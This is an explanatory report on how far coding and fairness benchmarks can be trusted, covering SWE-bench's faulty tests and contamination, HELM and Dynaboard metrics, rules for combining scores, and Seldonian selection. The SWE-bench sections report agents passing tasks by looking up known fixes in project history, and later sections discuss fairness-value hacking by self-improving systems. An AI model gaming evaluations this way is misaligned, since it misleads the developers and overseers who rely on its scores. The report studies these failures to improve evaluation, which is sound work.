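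## SWE-bench: what a passing score says about real software work

An honest agent can also receive the wrong score if the tests are faulty. SWE-bench, which the Darwin Gödel Machine used to select its agents, relies on tests that software developers wrote to check their own repairs, and these are not always a fair check of someone else's repairs.

### From bug report to task

The creators of SWE-bench collected bugs that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task combines an issue, which is a user's report of a problem, with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and these all included new tests along with the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how a task works:

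1. The evaluator restores the project's code to its state before the fix.
2. The agent receives this code and the text of the issue, but not the tests, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code).
3. The evaluator runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check that the patch resolves the issue.
4. The evaluator also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that the patch has not broken anything else.

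The agent solves the task only if every test passes. Grading is therefore easy and repeatable, but some tests check for things that the issue never mentions. In one task, a user reported that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored its "copy" setting. The tests required the function to give a warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on while discussing the fix, so an agent that only made the setting work would have failed.

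OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three people examined each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. The developers flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. After removing 68.3% of the tasks, OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and published them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score with an open-source scaffold rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks were nearly impossible.

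Developers soon began using SWE-bench Verified scores to choose between versions of their systems. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the top score of 49%, Anthropic pointed out that the benchmark measures a whole agent, meaning the model together with its scaffold, and that other developers had greatly improved their results by changing the scaffold around the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine automated the process of changing the scaffold. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote in a comment on the forum Hacker News that the top score was 93.9% by April 2026.

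SWE-bench scores can mislead in three ways. Tests may reject correct work or accept incorrect work, and an agent may recall or look up the answer. Wrongful rejections lower the score and the other two problems raise it, so the total can look plausible even when many individual results are wrong.

### Correct work rejected

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the tasks.

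In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three even though its description mentions only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

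OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks. The 82 tasks behind that rate are 16% of the benchmark. The 362 tasks that were not audited probably include few whose tests reject correct work, since o3 passed them consistently. Some of their tests could still accept incorrect work, which an audit of failures would miss.

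Brand and Denain (2025), writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark's overall error rate was only 5 to 10%. They inspected 40 of the tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. Part of the difference may come from the number of reviewers, since six engineers are more likely than one or two to notice a hidden requirement. Reviewers also have to decide how much a competent programmer should be able to guess.

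OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. If no agent could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. An agent that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. Either many of the faults were less serious than OpenAI thought, or the agent had information about what the hidden tests required.

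OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. According to Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, the average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files, and human experts wrote a clear description and a list of requirements for each task. Still, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

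OpenAI published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each of them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The supervised agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same detailed review, so the true share could be higher.

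These totals include tasks whose main fault was overly lenient tests, which was 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding those, both reviews found overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions in 23 to 25% of tasks. An independent audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

### Answers recalled or looked up

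Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark's tasks or solutions. The risk is high for SWE-bench because developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested for it by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked each strong result to ensure that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its line number.

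OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the experiment shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is stronger evidence that contamination affects scores. In one of these tasks, the tests require an "edit_only" setting that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django added this setting around version 4.1. A model can therefore pass a faulty test by recalling a detail that the description omits, which may partly explain how scores rose above 84%.

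An agent can also look up the answer during the test. Each project's change history includes the fix unless the evaluator removes it, and the fix is usually on the internet as well. Jain examined this for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and its own models. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that 63% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 passed on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieving the known fix. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to gmagazine. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) reports drops of only about 1 point for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

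The 63% figure overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on lookups. If all the figures describe the same test, the model looked up the fix on about 400 of the 731 tasks but lost only about 100 passes without lookups. It could apparently pass most of the others without them, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. Some models depend on lookups more heavily. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points, and *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a loss of 21.48 points for another highly ranked model after evaluators closed such leaks.

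### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

A patch can pass every test without being good enough to use. To measure how often this happens, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches as they normally would. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

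Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate, the share of tasks on which maintainers accepted its patch, by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

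After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automated tests did. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection:

- The patch did not resolve the issue correctly.
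- It damaged other parts of the program.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two mean that incorrect work passed the tests. Poor code is different, because the tests were never meant to measure code quality, though it matters to people who must maintain the program for years. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in the quality of its code.

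METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer objects. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The issues were also small, and the average human fix was about 17 lines. The longer patches in SWE-bench Pro give a maintainer more to object to, so the gap there may be wider.

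METR also checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This need not conflict with OpenAI's audit, because a test that is too strict affects the result only when the patch is otherwise correct. METR did not choose these patches at random, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate of 15%.

### The same model with a different scaffold

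A score also depends on the tools and instructions around the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers scaffolds the most important choice in setting up such a test. Brand and Denain had collected earlier examples:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
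| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (standard) | 70.2% (customised) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) |

Some of the low scores came from models that could not use the tools provided but may still have been able to program. Newer models may be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared two scaffolds and found a gap of 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for GPT-5.4.

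Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading commercial one for measuring a model's best performance. A self-improving agent that edits its own scaffold needs a different comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench, for example, came entirely from changes to its scaffold. To measure such a gain, developers should hold the model, computing budget and access to outside information constant. Otherwise, a new version may score higher because it makes more attempts at each task or has access to the project's history.

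Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one way to limit that access. Its evaluators run only the 484 tasks that work reliably on their machines, with the network blocked and all project history after the date of the issue deleted. These restrictions stop agents from looking up the fix, but they can't stop a model from remembering it. They also make the test less realistic, since programmers routinely use the internet.

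### Construct validity and rankings

SWE-bench's construct validity depends on what people use the score to claim. Brand and Denain found that about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half come from Django, half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and 87% are bug fixes rather than new features or reorganised code. A high score achieved without looking up answers is therefore good evidence that an agent can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects well enough to pass the tests.

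A SWE-bench score is much weaker evidence for broader claims. METR's results contradict the claim that an agent with a score of 60% can resolve 60% of real issues without further help. The benchmark has no private company code, so it cannot show how an agent performs on programs absent from its training data. Its bug fixes also differ from self-modification, which mostly adds new features.

A flawed benchmark can still rank systems correctly, as the old ImageNet test did. This holds when a fault affects every system equally. Suppose that 16% of tasks are impossible, and two agents can solve 80% and 70% of the rest. They will score about 67% and 59%, so the better agent still ranks first, with a slightly smaller lead. METR itself says that developers can still use benchmarks to compare models.

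The reply fails when a fault favours some systems over others. METR's data contain a possible example. It estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
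| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both standards, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which would explain the drop. However, the estimates are imprecise, and METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate time horizons in general.

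Lookups can distort a ranking even more. In Cursor's experiment, restricting them lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by about 13 points more than GPT-5.5's, so an Opus lead of that size on the unrestricted test could have come entirely from retrieved answers.

The scoring rule also matters when results are more than pass or fail. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks in which agents make programs faster, in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* One benchmark weighted poor results so heavily that the ten worst of its 498 tasks could make up 59 to 83% of the weight in an agent's score. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for such results, 8 of 28 pairs of agents changed order, although the agents' patches were the same.

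Self-improving systems avoid some of these problems because they usually compare two versions of an agent that use the same model. Both versions remember the same answers and face the same faulty tests, so much of the error cancels out. The error from looking up answers does not cancel out if one version does it more often than the other. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that a model's SWE-bench Pro score at the AI company Poolside rose 20% to about 64% over a weekend of training because the agent could find the fixes in the project history. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar rise.

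### Both benchmarks in late 2026

OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed". SWE-bench Pro has lost support too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already removed it from its rankings because some models copied solutions from project histories.

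Some companies still publish SWE-bench Pro scores, but they are hard to compare. In September 2026 the software company Morph listed a top score of 61.5% in Scale AI's standardised tests and 89.9% among results reported by the models' developers. Different models earned these two scores, so scaffolds and safeguards account for only part of the gap. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which led the standardised tests, scored ten points lower on a separate set of private commercial code. Several of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, had no entry.

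No single successor has replaced them. Press recommends multilingual and multimodal versions of SWE-bench and newer benchmarks from the same team, such as CodeClash and AlgoTune. Others cite DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench, but Luu, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, questions whether either supports the comparisons people draw from it.

OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, instead of adapting old pull requests. It has also used private tasks with trained human graders in GDPVal, its benchmark of professional work. Private tasks make it less likely that a model can recall or look up the answer, and human graders can accept a correct solution that the task's author did not anticipate. But OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive, and it would be impractical to have a panel grade every candidate when a self-improving system produces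 hundreds of them. Developers could use graders to check the few versions they plan to release.

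## HELM and Dynaboard: scoring fairness and robustness beside accuracy

Private tasks and expert graders make a coding score more trustworthy, but the score still provides no incentive to protect properties it omits, such as fairness and robustness. When resources are limited, there is an incentive to sacrifice those properties for a higher score.

### What happens to an omitted property

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. An optimiser receives a score that depends on only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. Resources are limited, so the possible states $s$ satisfy $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. They prove that if the optimiser maximises the score and settles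 on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value.

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in the final state. The optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward the score. The score would go up, so the state could not have been final.

For example, suppose a developer divides 12 units of effort among accuracy ($a$), fairness ($f$) and robustness ($r$), and the value of the result is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{f}+\sqrt{r}$. An equal split gives $3\times\sqrt{4}=6$. If the benchmark scores only accuracy, the developer puts all the effort there and the value is $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.5$.

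The damage can come late in the optimisation. If the system starts with one unit of effort in each property and nine units unspent, its value is 3. An optimiser that puts the spare units into accuracy first will raise the value to $\sqrt{10}+1+1\approx 5.2$. It then has to take effort away from fairness and robustness to raise accuracy further, and the value falls to 3.5. A developer who checked all three properties before the spare units ran out would have seen nothing wrong.

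In this example the final value is still higher than the starting value, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their first result alone doesn't imply a bad outcome. They also show that the loss has no limit, roughly, if no attribute can grow or shrink forever while total value stays above a fixed level, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The loss in the example is limited because effort can't fall below zero.

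For software, the most doubtful assumption is that lowering one property always makes it possible to raise another. Fixing a bug can make a program more accurate and more robust at once. The theorem describes what happens once no such improvements remain, and a short search may end before then. But a fixed model size or running cost can create trade-offs much earlier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting an optimiser's side effects or revising its objective as it works. Revising the objective depends on somebody noticing which properties are getting worse, which is easier if the evaluation measures them.

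### Testing with altered inputs

HELM is an evaluation suite that measures many properties of language models on the same tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language. It used seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on 17.9% of these scenarios, and HELM raised that to 96.0%.

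HELM measures robustness by altering the input, for example by adding typing errors, and measures fairness with changes such as rewriting the input in another dialect. For tasks with a single correct answer, a model gets credit for an input only if it answers every version correctly. This score is like accuracy under attack, except that HELM uses a fixed set of alterations instead of searching for the most damaging one.

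Dynaboard, a platform from Facebook AI, measures fairness and robustness slightly differently, by counting the answers that stay the same when the input is changed, whether or not they are right (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). Developers submit a model and the platform runs it on its own servers, which prevents them from reporting only their best results. It also records the model's speed, memory use and performance, an accuracy-style score called F1. For fairness, it applies the swap test to gendered words and names, replacing "James" with "Jamal", for example. For robustness, it adds typing errors and small changes of wording.

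As a baseline in their three classification tasks, Ma and colleagues included a model that always gives the same answer. Because its answers never change, it scored 100 for both fairness and robustness in every task. On sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative, it even beat a real classifier overall:

| Model | Performance | Fairness | Robustness | Overall score |
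|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| Same answer every time | 35.93 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 57.94 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

HELM's score does not have this weakness. A constant answer that is right 36% of the time on ordinary inputs is also right 36% of the time on altered ones, so it gets a low score. But if a developer reports only the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered inputs, the constant answer again looks perfect because the drop is zero.

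### Fairness-value hacking

Ma and colleagues describe including the fairness score as a difficult choice, because it could encourage false claims of fairness and "fairness-value hacking". They kept it because they considered fairness too important to leave out and preferred an imperfect metric to none.

A self-improving system could exploit the metric without giving constant answers. It could delete names and pronouns from every input before classifying it, so that swapping them would make no difference. For sentiment analysis, this might be a real improvement. But the system could still make more errors on texts in one dialect than in another, and the swap test would not detect the difference.

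Ma and colleagues caution that a poor score shows room for improvement, but a good score doesn't show that a model is fair. Their test covers only swaps between men and women and among four ethnic categories. They dropped gender-neutral versions because automatic substitution produced too many ungrammatical sentences. On hate speech, the test may also make models look too sensitive, because the swaps create examples of abuse against groups such as men or white people, and the training data contained none.

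These are good reasons not to select systems on the score alone, but weaker reasons to omit it. Leaving a property out gives it no protection, while even an imperfect metric prevents the losses it can detect. The metric does harm if people stop looking for other kinds of unfairness once the score is high.

### Why a correlation may not last

Selecting on accuracy alone is not enough, because accurate models are not always fair and robust. Liang and colleagues found strong correlations among the three metrics across all scenarios, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three. But there were exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on a set of questions about stories, with 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% on altered versions of the questions.

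Part of the correlation comes from how HELM measures fairness and robustness. Both scores are accuracies on altered inputs, and a model that can't answer the original question will seldom be able to answer a harder version. Suppose that accuracy varies among models with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the drop on altered inputs varies with a standard deviation of 5 points and has nothing to do with accuracy. The correlation between accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs is still

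$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2+5^2}}\approx 0.95.$$

A self-improving system compares candidates that are much more alike. If their accuracies have a standard deviation of only 2 points and the drops vary as before, the correlation is 0.37. A new version that is 2 points more accurate than the one it replaces will then do worse on altered inputs nearly 40% of the time.

Selecting on accuracy can also weaken the relationship between accuracy and robustness. Suppose an agent corrects the spelling of each request first, and the benchmark contains no spelling mistakes. A new version that skips this step has more time for the task and scores higher, but it does worse with real users, who do misspell words. An optimiser that selects on accuracy would keep this change, whereas developers of the models in HELM had little reason to make it.

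HELM also measures how well models predict the text of Twitter posts with demographic information, in bits per byte (lower is better). Meta's OPT (175B) was the most accurate model, but it scored 2.114 on African American English, 40% higher than its 1.506 on White English.

### Combining the metrics

A system that selects on several metrics needs a rule for combining them. The table shows three invented models on a task with two equally common answers. Fairness is the percentage of answers that stay the same when names change, and robustness is the percentage that stay the same when typing errors appear. Model C always gives the same answer.

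| Model | Accuracy | Fairness | Robustness | Weighted sum | Mean win rate | Exchange rates | Worst score | Passes gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 82 | 60 | 80.5 | 50% | **95.3** | 60 | No |
| B | 85 | 80 | 75 | **81.3** | 33% | 93.8 | **75** | **Yes** |
| C | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 | **67%** | 89.9 | 50 | Yes |

The weighted sum gives accuracy half the weight and each of the other metrics a quarter. B wins with these weights, but C would win with 83.3 if the weights were equal. The result also depends on how widely the scores on each metric are spread. If half of the typing errors were too slight to change any model's answer, robustness would rise to 80 for A and 87.5 for B, and A would win overall.

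HELM's mean win rate avoids this problem because it ignores the size of a lead. It is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all metrics. But C wins because it comes first on two of the three metrics, even though its answers are useless. The result also depends on which other models are included. Adding two poor variants of A, each with scores of 70, 81 and 50, moves A ahead of C by 75% to 67%. A developer who can enter several models could do this deliberately.

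Dynaboard converts every metric into points of performance before it adds them up. It sorts the models by performance and looks at each neighbouring pair. The exchange rate for a metric $M$ is the average of

$$\left|\frac{M(x_i)-M(x_{i+1})}{\text{perf}(x_i)-\text{perf}(x_{i+1})}\right|$$

over all pairs. In the table, one point of accuracy is worth 1.86 points of robustness or 0.49 points of fairness. B's lead of 15 points in robustness therefore counts as only 8, and A wins. Ma and colleagues chose this method because more common ways of standardising scores gave strange results. One such method ranked T5, a large language model, below the constant answer on some tasks because T5 used so much memory. They give performance half the total weight, since equal weights would favour useless models that are small and fast.

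These exchange rates describe differences among existing models, which may have little to do with what people value. They are also easy to distort. If a developer adds a copy of A with an accuracy of 89.9 and a robustness of 50, the new pair has a ratio of 100, and B's 15-point lead in robustness counts for less than half a point. Ma and colleagues treat the default rates as a starting point and let each user change the weights. That works well for a person choosing a model, but a self-improving system needs weights and exchange rates that stay fixed for the whole run.

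Another rule is to rank models by their worst score. This favours B and makes an optimiser work on the weakest property, but it can sacrifice too much on the other metrics. A model with 76 on every metric would beat B, although it is 9 points less accurate and only one point more robust. The rule also treats 75% accuracy and 75% stability as equally good, though they may not be.

Acceptance gates require only a minimum score on each secondary metric. In the table, the gates are 80 for fairness and 70 for robustness. B and C pass, and B wins because it is more accurate than C. Lowering the robustness gate to 60 would let A through, and A would win.

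Even low gates can prevent most of the damage from an omitted property. In the example with 12 units of effort, selecting on accuracy alone gives a value of 3.5. Requiring at least one unit each for fairness and robustness raises the value to 5.2, and requiring two units each raises it to 5.7, close to the maximum of 6, because the first units of each property are the most valuable. The optimiser will still push both properties down to the gates, so developers should set each gate at a level they would accept in the final system.

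Gates also need enough data. With 50 tasks from a minority group, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 7 points, so a candidate whose true accuracy for that group is 5 points below the gate will pass nearly a quarter of the time. A system that tests hundreds of candidates will therefore let many bad ones through unless it uses more tasks or requires a safety margin.

### Diversity and stability

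A new metric is most useful when it ranks models differently from the existing ones, but such differences make the overall ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this trade-off in 18 benchmarks. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. They define diversity as how differently the tasks rank the models, and sensitivity as how far irrelevant changes can move models in the overall ranking.

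The definition of an irrelevant change depends on the rule. For the seven benchmarks that average scores, it is a change to a task that doesn't alter the order of models on that task, such as replacing some correct labels with random ones. Replacing labels shrinks the differences between models' scores, which reduces the task's influence on the average. For the 11 benchmarks that combine rankings, an irrelevant change is the addition of weaker models.

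The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive in both groups. A benchmark that repeats one task is perfectly stable but has no diversity, while one with random rankings has the most diversity and the least stability. Zhang and Hardt found that no existing benchmark did better than a straight line between these two extremes. They measured sensitivity to the most damaging changes, so accidental changes would usually do less harm. But an optimiser with any influence over the tasks or the list of competitors could find damaging changes by searching.

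Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting, also limits benchmarks that combine rankings. It rules out any method that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, gives no single voter complete control and compares any two candidates without regard to the others. The theorem assumes that any combination of votes is possible, so a benchmark can avoid this limit if its metrics follow a regular pattern.

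Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such patterns in a version of HELM with 57 school and university subjects. With suitable patterns, a majority vote among metrics gives a consistent ranking. One of these patterns held on every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that they tested. But they also found contradictions when they compared models on accuracy and efficiency. In formal logic, three models gave these results:

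| Model | Accuracy | Time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

If shorter times and answers are better, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two metrics. A self-improving system that accepted any candidate with a majority of wins could cycle through these models forever and record an improvement at every step. Gordienko and colleagues found similar cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A weighted sum with fixed weights prevents them, apart from measurement error, because the total has to rise each time. Requiring each candidate to have higher accuracy and pass fixed gates also prevents them.

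One advantage of mean win rate is that training on the benchmark's tasks helps a model less than it would under a simple average. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, a developer would have to train on to bring a given model into first place. Across 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under a simple average. Training on a task can raise a very low score to nearly 100%, which greatly increases the average, but mean win rate gives the same credit for a narrow win as for a wide one. This protection depends on having many tasks. In the invented example, which had only three metrics, coming first on two was enough.

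### Fairness in agent benchmarks

Designers of agent benchmarks rarely have to choose among these rules, because they rarely measure fairness. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 1,300 papers, after checking its judgements against the researchers' own on a sample of 54. Only 1.9% of papers reported a fairness metric, while 20.7% reported cost and 77.6% reported neither. Most of the papers that measured fairness were mainly about fairness or safety, and only two had added it to a benchmark with another purpose.

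The figure for fairness is approximate because the human reviewers often disagreed about what counted. One paper counted as measuring fairness because it compared agents' performance in 11 languages. Rystrøm and colleagues did not count robustness metrics because papers defined robustness in too many different ways, so the review does not estimate how often agent benchmarks measure it.

Fairness scores can themselves lack robustness. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, built a test of 3,145 multiple-choice questions from existing bias benchmarks. A typical question asks which of two people did something, offers both as answers, and gives no evidence either way. The correct choice is "Not enough information". Jung and colleagues then added text designed to provoke a biased answer. Some prompts gave the model a persona, some told it not to refuse, and others introduced typing errors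 or reworded the question. The table shows average accuracy on the same questions with and without these changes:

| Model | Original questions | With adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 78.4% |
| Solar-10.7b | 76.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama3-8b | 66.6% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.0% | 40.5% |
| Llama2-13b | 46.5% | 42.0% |
| Gemma-7b | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama2-7b | 14.9% | 10.9% |

Llama3-8b scored 20 points higher than Llama2-13b on the original questions, so a developer who used them to choose between the two would have picked Llama3-8b. Under the adversarial prompts, Llama2-13b was 5 points ahead. Prompts that gave the model a conflicting instruction hurt Llama3-8b the most, reducing its accuracy from 73.4% to 19.5%, but had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

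The size of these drops depends on how Jung and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that an older model, GPT-3.5, answered correctly without an adversarial prompt and usually got wrong with one. Randomly chosen questions and prompts would probably have caused smaller drops, while an attack tailored to each model could have caused larger ones. The models are also several generations old by late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

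FLEX has the same weakness as Dynaboard's stability tests. "Not enough information" is always correct, so a model that chose it every time would score 100% in both columns. To catch such a model, a benchmark would need questions that contain enough evidence for an answer.

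## Predicting student grades: fairness as a condition on model selection

A developer who accepts or rejects models by their fairness score needs enough data to tell an acceptable gap between groups from an unacceptable one. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) builds this requirement into training. Its method chooses a model, then tests it on data not used to choose it. The method returns the model only if the test shows, at a stated confidence level, that unfairness is below a limit. Otherwise, it returns no model.

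### Lower predictions for women

The main example uses the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task is to use a student's scores on nine entrance exams to predict their average grade, on a scale from 0 to 4, over the first three semesters at university. A university could use such predictions to filter applications.

Thomas and colleagues measure unfairness as the difference between the average prediction errors for women and men:

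$$d=E[\hat y-Y\mid\text{woman}]-E[\hat y-Y\mid\text{man}],$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted grade and $Y$ the actual one. A model may predict higher grades for one sex if that sex earns them. It is unfair by this definition if it rates one sex too high relative to the other.

| Method | $d$ in grade points |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
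| Linear regression, weak penalty for unfairness | −0.26 |
| Linear regression, strong penalty for unfairness | −0.04 |
| Thomas and colleagues' method | 0.03 |
| Their method, weak penalty added | 0.03 |
| Their method, strong penalty added | 0.01 |

The models predicted grades from exam scores alone, but leaving out gender did not prevent the gap. Women earned better grades than men with similar exam results, so a formula fitted to everyone predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men. A strong enough penalty removed most of the gap, but a developer could not have known in advance how strong to make it. The fairer models also had slightly larger errors overall.

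### A procedure that can return no model

Thomas and colleagues call their approach "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For the grade data it has four steps:

1. Divide the students into two parts, with 20% for choosing a model and 80% for testing it.
2. On the first part, find the most accurate model that seems likely to pass the test. To be cautious, double the expected margin of error.
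3. On the second part, pair women with men and subtract the man's prediction error from the woman's. Call the mean of these differences $\bar Z$, their standard deviation $\sigma$ and the number of pairs $m$.
4. Return the model only if

$$|\bar Z|+t_{1-\delta/2,\,m-1}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\le\epsilon.$$

Otherwise, the method returns "No Solution Found". Here $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, close to 1.96 for these settings. Thomas and colleagues set the limit $\epsilon$ at 0.05 grade points and the permitted error $\delta$ at 5%, so the method should return a model with a gap above 0.05 at most one time in twenty.

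The Seldonian test rejects a model unless there is enough evidence that it is fair, so a small sample lets almost nothing through. Under the more usual approach of rejecting a model only when its gap is statistically significant, the same sample would let through almost anything. This is a good reason to reserve four-fifths of the data for testing, especially as the remaining students, about 8,700, are plenty for fitting a formula with nine exam scores.

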